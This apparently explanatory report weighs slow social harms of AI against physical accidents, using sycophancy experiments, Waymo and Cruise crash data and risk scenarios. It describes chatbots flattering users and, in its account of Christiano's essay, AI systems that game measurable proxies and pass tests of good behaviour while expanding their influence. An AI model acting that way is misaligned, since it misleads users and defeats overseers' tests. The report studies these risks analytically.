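# Slow social harms of AI compared with physical accidents: trust, manipulation, wealth and quality of life

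## What is a slow harm, and how does it differ from an accident?

Artificial intelligence can harm people suddenly or slowly. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does its damage within seconds, at a place and time that investigators can identify. Other harms build up over months or years, as when people come to trust each other less, rely on advice that flatters them, or find that most of the gains from a new technology went to others. Early technical work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, focused largely on failures of particular machines. Some researchers have since argued that gradual social harms deserve as much attention, and a stronger view is that they matter more.

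A slow harm builds up gradually, with no single event that marks it. It is usually small for each person and spread over many people. An accident is an unintended event, with a definite start and end, in which an AI system directly causes physical injury, death or damage.

### Two cases

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the car's speed as 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph stretch. The girl had got out of a queuing car and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. Five days later the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National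 Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation. Its opening file (NHTSA, 2026) lists one crash, one injury, no deaths and an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of driving system.

Suppose a chatbot with ten million users agrees with them a little too readily. No one is physically hurt. One user decides she was right all along instead of phoning her brother to apologise, and another sticks with a business plan that a blunter adviser would have talked him out of. Most users notice nothing and make most of their decisions as they would have anyway.

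The chatbot is invented, but similar ones exist. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its user too much. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers gave some of them a sycophantic model and the others a model altered to be less sycophantic. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than the others did, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

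That is a sizeable effect for one conversation. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight afterwards. They also compared one chatbot with another, so their result doesn't show whether people would have judged better with no chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would have, because the baseline model in that experiment was measurably sycophantic and its advice still improved people's accuracy on average where there was a correct answer. So the claim that a real chatbot makes its users' judgement worse overall, as the imaginary one is assumed to, needs separate evidence.

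| | Driverless car, one pedestrian | Chatbot, ten million users |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Seconds, with a date and time | Months or years of use, with no clear start |
| People affected | One | Ten million |
| Severity for each | Minor here; in another crash, death | Slight for most, perhaps serious for a few |
| Visibility | Video, an emergency call, two federal inquiries | No single conversation need look wrong |
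| Attribution | The car plainly hit her; whether a careful driver would have done better is open to dispute | Tangled up with each user's temperament, friends and troubles |
| Reversibility | Minor injuries heal; deaths do not | Unclear: the maker can change the model, but lost friendships may stay lost |

The row on visibility is the one that Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, dwell on. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions the assistant goes on validating the same story, and the user finds it harder to consider any other. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and study it. A slow loss of interest in other people's views may leave nothing to copy.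 (Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration of a risk, and do not claim that assistants in general behave this way.)

Reversibility is harder to assess than it looks in the table. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that friends and family can push back where a chatbot would not, which ought to limit the damage. But it also found that repeatedly discussing personal dilemmas with sycophantic AI changed how people approached those relationships. If the chatbot weakens the relationships that would have corrected it, the harm is less reversible than it would seem from any one user's chat history.

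### Exposure and attribution

Two further terms come up whenever anyone tries to compare these cases.

Exposure is the amount of use or contact through which a harm could occur. Someone who cooks every evening burns a finger more often than someone who rarely cooks, despite probably being the better cook, so the fair comparison is burns per meal. For cars the natural measure is miles driven, and one injured child is weak evidence about Waymo's safety unless we know how many miles its cars have driven. For a chatbot the obvious measure is the number of conversations, but this works less well. Li and colleagues argue that repetition itself changes the effect, because an answer can become more credible when the user hears it again, and a request more persuasive once trust has formed. The harms may well be very different when a thousand people have one conversation each than when one person has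 a thousand, even though total exposure is the same.

Attribution means establishing how much of a change would not have happened without AI. Suppose a man starts drinking coffee in the evening the same month he starts a stressful job, and he begins to sleep badly. To work out how much the coffee contributed, he has to know how he would have slept that month without it, which he can't observe.

Accidents raise this problem too, in a smaller form. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car braked to under 6 mph before hitting a girl in Santa Monica, and that in the company's computer model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. By that account, the car did less harm than a human driver would have. But the comparison depends heavily on what the imagined driver was doing before the girl appeared.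 A cautious driver might already have slowed down on seeing a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA set out to examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution there. Still, the dispute is limited to a few seconds of driving, and there is video of them.

The cause of harm is much harder to establish for the chatbot's users. Li and colleagues note that if a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Random assignment avoids this problem for a single conversation, which is why the experiment by Cheng and colleagues is informative. Random assignment is far harder to arrange for years of use, particularly once the friends and relatives of everyone in the comparison group use the same product.

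### Where the distinction comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. One of its examples is a robot that knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for moving a box across the room. The paper strongly supports work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but sets these topics aside as a different class of problem.

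Their definition is broader than the one given above because it does not require the harm to be sudden or physical. A chatbot that flatters people would arguably qualify if its designers wanted it to give good advice but trained it on users' approval. The narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes a crash from ten million slightly distorted judgements. The choice of definition also had consequences for later research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit the 2016 paper with setting the field's early technical agenda, and complain that researchers still often treat work on bias, misinformation and concentrated power as marginal to AI safety.

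By 2019, people usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, meaning unethical use such as a fraudster sending out faked audio. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the machine that failed or the person who abused it. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. They added a structural perspective, which covers harm that arises because a technology changes people's situation and incentives. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking schedules pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which may have helped bring on the war even though the trains ran as intended, though historians still debate this. For AI, they mention monopoly,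 the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy.

Many slow harms are structural in this sense, but "structural" describes a harm's cause, while "slow" describes how it unfolds. A sudden accident can also have structural causes, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example shows. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a person even though it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they feared a twitchy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

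Some people also dislike the older labels, "accident" and "misuse", because negligence doesn't seem to fit either one. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took this to be its author's point. In the same thread, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied, in effect, that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. In this report, too, an accident must be unintended but can be blameworthy to any degree.

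The idea of a harm too gradual to be recognized as one came from environmental writing. *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (Nixon, 2013), an excerpt from a 2011 book by Rob Nixon, a professor of English, defines slow violence as "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space". His examples include climate change, deforestation, drifting toxins and the radioactive remains of wars. He argues that people usually think of violence as an event, so they don't count the casualties of a gradual process, and by the time those casualties appear, people have forgotten the cause. Politicians who face an election every two or four years have little reason to act on such harms. *Rob Nixon*, a summary from HVL, a Norwegian university college, traces the concept to Johan Galtung's "structural violence" (1969), which comes from inequalities of power and has no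 individual perpetrator.

The analogy with pollution supports the idea that a society can overlook a large harm because it is slow, but it is not evidence that AI is doing such harm. Toxicologists can show what a poison does to a body, whereas people often dispute whether AI causes the social harms attributed to it.

### Speed and size

How quickly a harm happens doesn't determine how severe it is. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the crash afterwards. *TASRA* also gives the example of small amounts of lead in food. Diners can't detect the lead in a particular meal, but over time it builds up and causes mental health problems, which across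 a population could damage institutions. Regulators dealt with this by testing food, without waiting for an event to prompt them.

Accidents also vary hugely in size, from one that bruises a child to the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. The Bhopal leak, which Nixon discusses, also became a slow harm, because it left pollution that will affect the area for decades. Gradual build-up can also lead to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares some AI risks to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible, and to nuclear weapons, where decades of accumulation raise the odds of a sudden war. Many other slow changes do little harm. If autocorrect has made a billion people slightly worse at spelling, that change is gradual and widespread but probably not very important.

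"Slow harm" describes a set of properties that tend to occur together. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists several of them separately, including delay before the harm appears, invisibility, and "scalability", its word for harms that are minor individually but severe across a population. The flash crash, for example, was large in scale but not delayed. Some slow harms are also ongoing conditions with no clear start or end.

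Suicides that follow long conversations with a chatbot do not fit either definition. The death happens on a particular date, so it is not a slow harm. But the chatbot does not directly cause the injury, as a car does, and whatever it contributed may have built up over weeks of conversation in which no single message would have alarmed a reviewer. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 figures, which show that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week had risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. It treats each conversation as below the threshold for an incident, but the conversations as significant when taken together. The figure does not show how many of those people would have been in the same state without ChatGPT. Classifying such deaths as either slow harms or accidents could skew a comparison of the two, so it seems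 best to count them separately.

### Three claims

Someone who says that slow harms matter more than accidents may mean any of three things:

1. Slow harms from AI already add up to more than accidents do.
2. Slow harms weaken society's ability to withstand shocks.
3. Slow harms can end in permanent loss by themselves.

The first claim is about the present. Testing it requires counting both kinds of harm and deciding how many slightly worse lives matter as much as one death, which can't be settled by counting. Multiplying a small loss by ten million makes it large, but also magnifies any error in estimating that loss. If the average effect is actually a benefit, the total is a large benefit.

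The second and third are mostly forecasts. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is a version of the second, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes it to collapse. The third needs no trigger, as in a story from *TASRA* where automated companies trade more and more with one another, and for years nearly everyone is better off. Eventually the companies no longer need human customers, and the change is so gradual that people cannot agree on when to act until it is too late. Other writers call this kind of loss gradual disempowerment.

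One of these claims can be true while another is false. Accidents might do more damage than slow harms today, which would make the first claim false without affecting the third. Bad advice might also do a lot of harm now without ever threatening anything permanent. Li and colleagues do not commit to any of the three claims. They argue that safety assessments built around vivid events and single outputs underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, which could be true even if accidents turned out to be worse.

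## How much direct physical harm has AI caused so far?

We need a rough estimate of the harm from accidents to test the claim that slow harms already outweigh it. No authority keeps a worldwide count of deaths and injuries caused by AI systems, so researchers rely on public incident databases, which draw heavily on news reports. These suggest a few dozen fatal accidents by early 2025, nearly all of them on roads. The evidence on driverless cars is much stronger, and so far they have injured people far less often than human drivers do.

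### Deaths in the incident databases

Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, looked for fatal and near-fatal cases in three databases as they stood in April 2025. Two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, can be searched by keyword, and Tuovinen tried "death" and related words such as "kill", "fatal" and "suicide". The third is a monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which uses AI to sort news articles and has its own severity label for deaths. Tuovinen, working alone, then grouped the results into five categories:

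- **Robots:** over 50 incidents, including well over 30 fatal crashes of automated vehicles and some 15 cases involving weapons or other military uses.
- **Essential services:** systems meant to protect or care for people, such as a gunfire detector linked to a police raid in which a teenager died, and a ranking of patients waiting for liver transplants.
- **Hazardous guidance:** mainly navigation apps whose directions led people to their deaths. By one anecdotal account, a family went to hospital after trusting an AI-written guide to wild mushrooms.
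- **Algorithmic recommendations:** deaths in which TikTok, Instagram or YouTube had allegedly influenced the victim or the killer.
- **Conversational agents:** chatbots that encouraged violence or self-harm, including two suspected links to suicide.

Only the robot category looks much like a tally of accidents, but fewer of its entries are AI accidents than first appears. Some of the robots had no AI, since industrial robots usually follow fixed programs and surgeons steer surgical robots by remote control. The military cases were mostly deliberate attacks, and in almost all of them a person decided to fire. Most of the road crashes involved Teslas, and in many of them it is unclear whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was switched on. The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of deaths, because one entry can cover a single car or a targeting system used throughout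 a war.

The search may also have missed some deaths. Tuovinen describes it as tentative, and it can't include deaths that no journalist or volunteer recorded. But even if the true number of fatal accidents were ten times higher, it would be in the hundreds over many years.

### How the United States counts crashes

Automated vehicles are the best-measured case because US regulators require companies to report their crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving within set conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Autopilot, controls steering and speed, but a human has to watch the road throughout.

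For both kinds, a company must report a serious crash within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user was struck. Operators of driverless cars must also report any crash that ends with a vehicle being towed, and must send monthly reports of lesser crashes, such as those where the damage probably exceeds $1,000. NHTSA decided to keep these rules in their current form and described them as an early-warning mechanism for defects (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

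NHTSA's crash reports can provide early warning without crash rates, but they can't be used to calculate those rates because companies don't have to tell the agency how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The reports on driver assistance are also less complete, because the cars mostly belong to private owners and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. Most of the road deaths Tuovinen found involve cars with driver assistance, for which the data is weaker.

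### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo is the only driverless operator that publishes enough mileage for a proper comparison with human drivers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It takes its own crashes from its federal reports and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas, excluding freeways. It weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

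Since this is a company assessing its own product, an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the federal reports on 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. Only 22% of the actual crashes on public roads met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. The researchers compared these 64 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, though they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

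| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Non-fatal injury (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Death (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24) | 0 | 0.02 | Too few miles to tell |

Multiplying a rate by the miles driven gives a number of crashes. On Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 3.77 × 271.3, or about 1,023, injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 0.67 × 271.3, or about 182. The difference is 841 injury crashes avoided. Each such crash hurts at least one person, so at least 841 fewer people were hurt, provided that Waymo's crashes don't injure more people apiece than human drivers' crashes do. (The federal forms record only the worst injury in each crash, so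 nobody can count the people directly.)

With the rates from Teoh and colleagues, the same calculation gives (1.49 − 0.28) × 271.3, or about 328 crashes avoided. That is less than half the earlier estimate, although the percentage reduction is almost identical. The number is lower partly because Teoh and colleagues left out Waymo's most trivial crashes and didn't adjust for crashes that human drivers fail to report. So the claim that Waymo has about 80% fewer injury crashes is more reliable than any particular estimate of how many people were spared injury.

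The 182 crashes include every crash that injured someone, regardless of who was at fault. Seven injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers.

### Disputes over the comparison

Many Waymos drive around empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how bad crashes are once they happen, but Waymo also has fewer crashes. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag opened, which doesn't depend on anyone being in its car, are also down by 82%. This suggests that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

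Jang's paper also gives a reason to be cautious about studies based on crash narratives, which the operators write. Jang had a language model read the narratives and decide which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model concluded this in only seven of them. Teoh and colleagues read the narratives themselves, which may have helped, but they also relied on the operators' accounts.

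The main dispute is over which human drivers to use for comparison. The average includes drivers who are drunk, texting or aggressive, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't make a car "safe". They consider it legitimate to compare cars with either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive, but they measured only against the first.

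A July report from a Hunter College research programme and the campaign group Open Plans attempted a stricter safety comparison, but the researchers later retracted it, citing discrepancies in the city's data. The report had put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers, based on only three Waymo crashes nationwide (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) looked at one of the three crashes. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit the line of stopped cars and killed someone in another vehicle.

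Their underlying request still seems reasonable. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging, but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers. If robotaxis mostly replace taxis, they should be compared with taxi drivers. Waymo replies that nobody publishes suitable crash and mileage data for taxi drivers. For now, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver in the same cities would, but little evidence on whether they injure fewer than a sober professional driver would.

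### Deaths involving robotaxis

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so this is limited evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. For the same reason, Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate.

Fatal crashes involving its cars have happened since then, but as the San Francisco case shows, a car can be "involved" in a crash while playing very little part in it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and that he died. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in Los Angeles two weeks earlier, in which a driver seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed the centre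 lines and hit a Waymo. Waymo had to report that crash to NHTSA, so the pedestrian's injury appears in the federal data on driverless cars. Neither account suggests that the robotaxi caused the initial collision, though in Dallas it may have added to the man's injuries.

### Why accidents attract so much attention

Waymos have also killed animals. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that these deaths set off local protests and that a San Francisco supervisor urged California's lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars could operate in their communities. Ordinary crashes kill more than 39,000 people on American roads in a typical recent year. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, the US association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars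 to be flawless but quietly accept human drivers' record.

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation for this sort of gap in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how voluntary, familiar and controllable they were. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation. Dread is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to take effect. Dread best predicted how risky ordinary people thought a hazard was, whereas experts' ratings mostly followed expected deaths.

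Slovic also argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can have enormous consequences if people take it as a signal of what is coming. His main example was the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power around the world. A train wreck, by contrast, can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because everyone already knows roughly how trains fail.

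A driverless car is new and out of the passenger's control, so Slovic's account would predict that people react strongly to its crashes. That reaction may be rational. One more drunk-driving death teaches people almost nothing about drunk driving, but the first few crashes of a new machine may reveal a flaw that every copy shares.

Slow harms fit his scheme less neatly. They are delayed and hard to observe, so they should seem unfamiliar, which raises perceived risk somewhat. But people feel little dread about a chatbot that agrees with them too readily, and it produces no event that could act as a signal.

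### Cruise, October 2023

The clearest case of an accident whose consequences went far beyond the injury involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

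Cruise staff met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff had intended the video to show the dragging and didn't mention it aloud. In some meetings, they played the video over a faulty internet connection. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another agency, although Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video.

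On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and then admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. That December General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi programme.

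A crash that a human driver began, and that injured one person, contributed to the end of Cruise, one of Waymo's main competitors. Teoh and colleagues count it, along with the 2018 Uber death, as one of two crashes that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down a programme. The accident probably wasn't the whole cause. General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, and Cruise might have kept its permits if it had described the dragging plainly on the first day. Regulators had good reason to trust the company less after it left out the most important fact. A tally of physical injuries would include the one badly hurt woman but not the loss of trust or the end of the company's programme.

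### What a low toll can't show

A low average injury rate can also hide a specific fault. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a federal investigation covering nearly 2,900 robotaxis. It examined whether a software fix had worked after reports that Waymos kept illegally passing stopped school buses. A software fault can be present in every car in the fleet, so it can endanger children on far more routes than one human driver could. Yet it may barely affect the injury rate until a car hits a child.

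The possible losses are larger where AI helps to run power grids, water supplies or other systems that depend on one another. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources on AI in engineered systems, warns that failures in critical infrastructure can spread from one system to the next, and that general-purpose AI is likely to complicate the risks beyond what current methods of checking can handle. This is a forecast, not an account of a past disaster.

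The toll so far is poor evidence against a future AI disaster. In March 1986, a month before Chernobyl, a count of the deaths caused by commercial nuclear reactors would have been reassuring. If the risk is independent and the same every year, ten years without a catastrophe can't rule out an annual chance as high as one in four, at 95% confidence. The risk from AI probably changes from year to year, because the systems keep changing and people keep giving them new tasks. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million people means 1,000 expected deaths a year, but about 99 out of 100 decades would pass without one.

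## Why might slow harms matter more than accidents?

The main arguments that slow harms matter more are about the future, because AI accidents have killed few people so far and the slow harms are hard to add up. Like the worry about a rare but enormous accident, these arguments concern a possible loss far larger than all the damage to date. But this loss would come gradually, through changes that each looked tolerable, and people might never face an event that forced them to act.

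### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, set out an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). The usual picture of an AI catastrophe is of a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. Christiano thought a different kind of failure was more likely, and the first half of his post describes a slow one. The argument is roughly this:

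1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice. It works badly for goals they can't, such as helping Bob decide whether he should.
2. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it will widen the gap between the two.
3. Institutions will use it to pursue proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what people care about. A company will pursue profit as a proxy for value to its customers, and a police force will try to reduce complaints.
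4. Under enough pressure, the proxy and the real goal come apart. Suppressing complaints eventually becomes easier than preventing crime.
5. People will fix the proxies for a while. As the systems grow more complicated, the fixing will itself need machine trial and error, which will need a proxy of its own.
6. So human intentions gradually lose their influence over where society goes.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". On his account, people really would get richer for a while. Many would have a vague sense that something was wrong and might push for reform, but they wouldn't know what to reform. An investor who tried to use her profits to improve the world might end up surrounded by advisers who were very good at convincing her that she had succeeded.

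The first three steps seem fairly safe to accept. A chatbot trained on its users' approval is a small example, since approval is a proxy for good advice and people in the sycophancy experiments rated flattering answers more highly. Step 5 is harder to accept, because companies and officials have always gamed their targets, and auditors, journalists and rivals have always caught some of them. Christiano's argument requires gaming to permanently outpace people's ability to catch it. He argues that people would have to use AI to catch it, and would have to train that AI on something measurable too. This is a plausible prediction about future systems, but the post offers no data for it.

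The second half of the post describes a sudden failure that could grow out of the slow one. Training might by chance produce a system that tends to expand its own influence. That system would score well, because high scores lead to wider use. Tests of good behaviour may not weed it out, since behaving well in tests is also a way to gain influence. Such systems might do useful work for years, while people came to depend heavily on machines they no longer understood. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems would fail, the failures would spread, and people would be unable to recover control.

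### Erosion, then a shock

The erosion plays a larger part in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. She argues against the view that an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, must be a single decisive event. She borrows her method from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another.

Her sequence begins with separate, local disturbances, such as a bug in one AI model or convincing fake videos spread by another. The effects then travel along existing connections, as when the failure of one power station overloads the next. They move through particular clusters of institutions, whereas she thinks the actions of a superintelligence might reach everywhere at once.

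Some of the effects grow as they spread. One AI system's error becomes larger when other systems build on its output, and some disturbances reinforce themselves. Surveillance can do this in politics, when people resist being watched and governments respond by watching them more. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself, until it reaches a threshold beyond which a fairly small trigger can cause an abrupt change.

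The argument has four premises: AI harms interact, interacting harms use up society's capacity to recover, a society with too little of this capacity will collapse when a shock arrives, and the collapse could be permanent. If all four are true, harms that are not existential on their own could add up to an existential catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh illustrates how slow harms could build into a catastrophe with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people hold more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven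 cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario makes the sequence easy to picture, but it illustrates the role of erosion poorly. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To show that slow harms caused the damage, we would need to know how a society with more trust and less inequality would have coped with the same attack.

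She answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but much weaker evidence that collapse would be permanent, since most of the economies it disrupted recovered within a few years.

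The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because researchers can use it to decide what to monitor: critical thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of instability. She also suggests testing the hypothesis in simulations, but leaves open how anyone would recognise that a threshold was close. Until someone can, the hypothesis will be hard to test, because years of growing disruption without a collapse would fit both her view and the view that society can absorb such harms.

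### A toy calculation

An invented example shows how much gradual erosion could matter. If the chance of an unrecoverable collapse is 0.1% a year and never changes, the chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.999 to the 30th power, or about 97%, so the chance of collapse is about 3%.

Now suppose that slow harms double the yearly chance every five years. It is 0.1% for the first five years, 0.2% for the next five, and so on up to 3.2% in the last five. The chance of collapse is then

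1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 × 0.968)⁵ ≈ 27%.

No slow harm in this example causes a collapse by itself. They make each year's shocks more dangerous, and this multiplies the total risk by nine. But the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed doubling, as other assumptions show:

| Yearly chance of collapse, starting at 0.1% | Chance of collapse within 30 years |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3% |
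| Doubles every ten years | 7% |
| Doubles every five years | 27% |
| Doubles every three years | 98% |
| Doubles every five years, then returns to 0.1% after year 15 | 5% |

No one has measured this rate or shown that the risk doubles steadily at all. Kasirzadeh describes her diagram of rising risk as a qualitative sketch that makes no specific predictions about timing or severity. The chance of a collapse within 15 years is about 1.5% if the risk is constant and 3.4% if it doubles every five years, so 15 years without a collapse would give people almost no evidence about whether the risk was constant or doubling.

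The last row is the most hopeful because most of the extra risk disappears if people notice the erosion halfway through and reverse it, even after doing nothing for 15 years. The extra risk therefore depends heavily on whether they would notice, and whether they could still do anything about it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, leave out the shock altogether. They argue that ordinary competition could cost people their influence over society even if AI improves steadily and no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper makes six claims:

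1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently produce outcomes that broadly suit people, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces much of that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
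4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans have.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others. A company can spend money on political influence, for instance, and use the influence to make more money.
6. If enough of the systems drift together, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

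The dependence in claim 2 is easy to overlook because no one has ever lived without it. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because the customer has money, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work. If AI did that work more cheaply, the economy could keep producing things, but businesses would have less reason to produce them for her.

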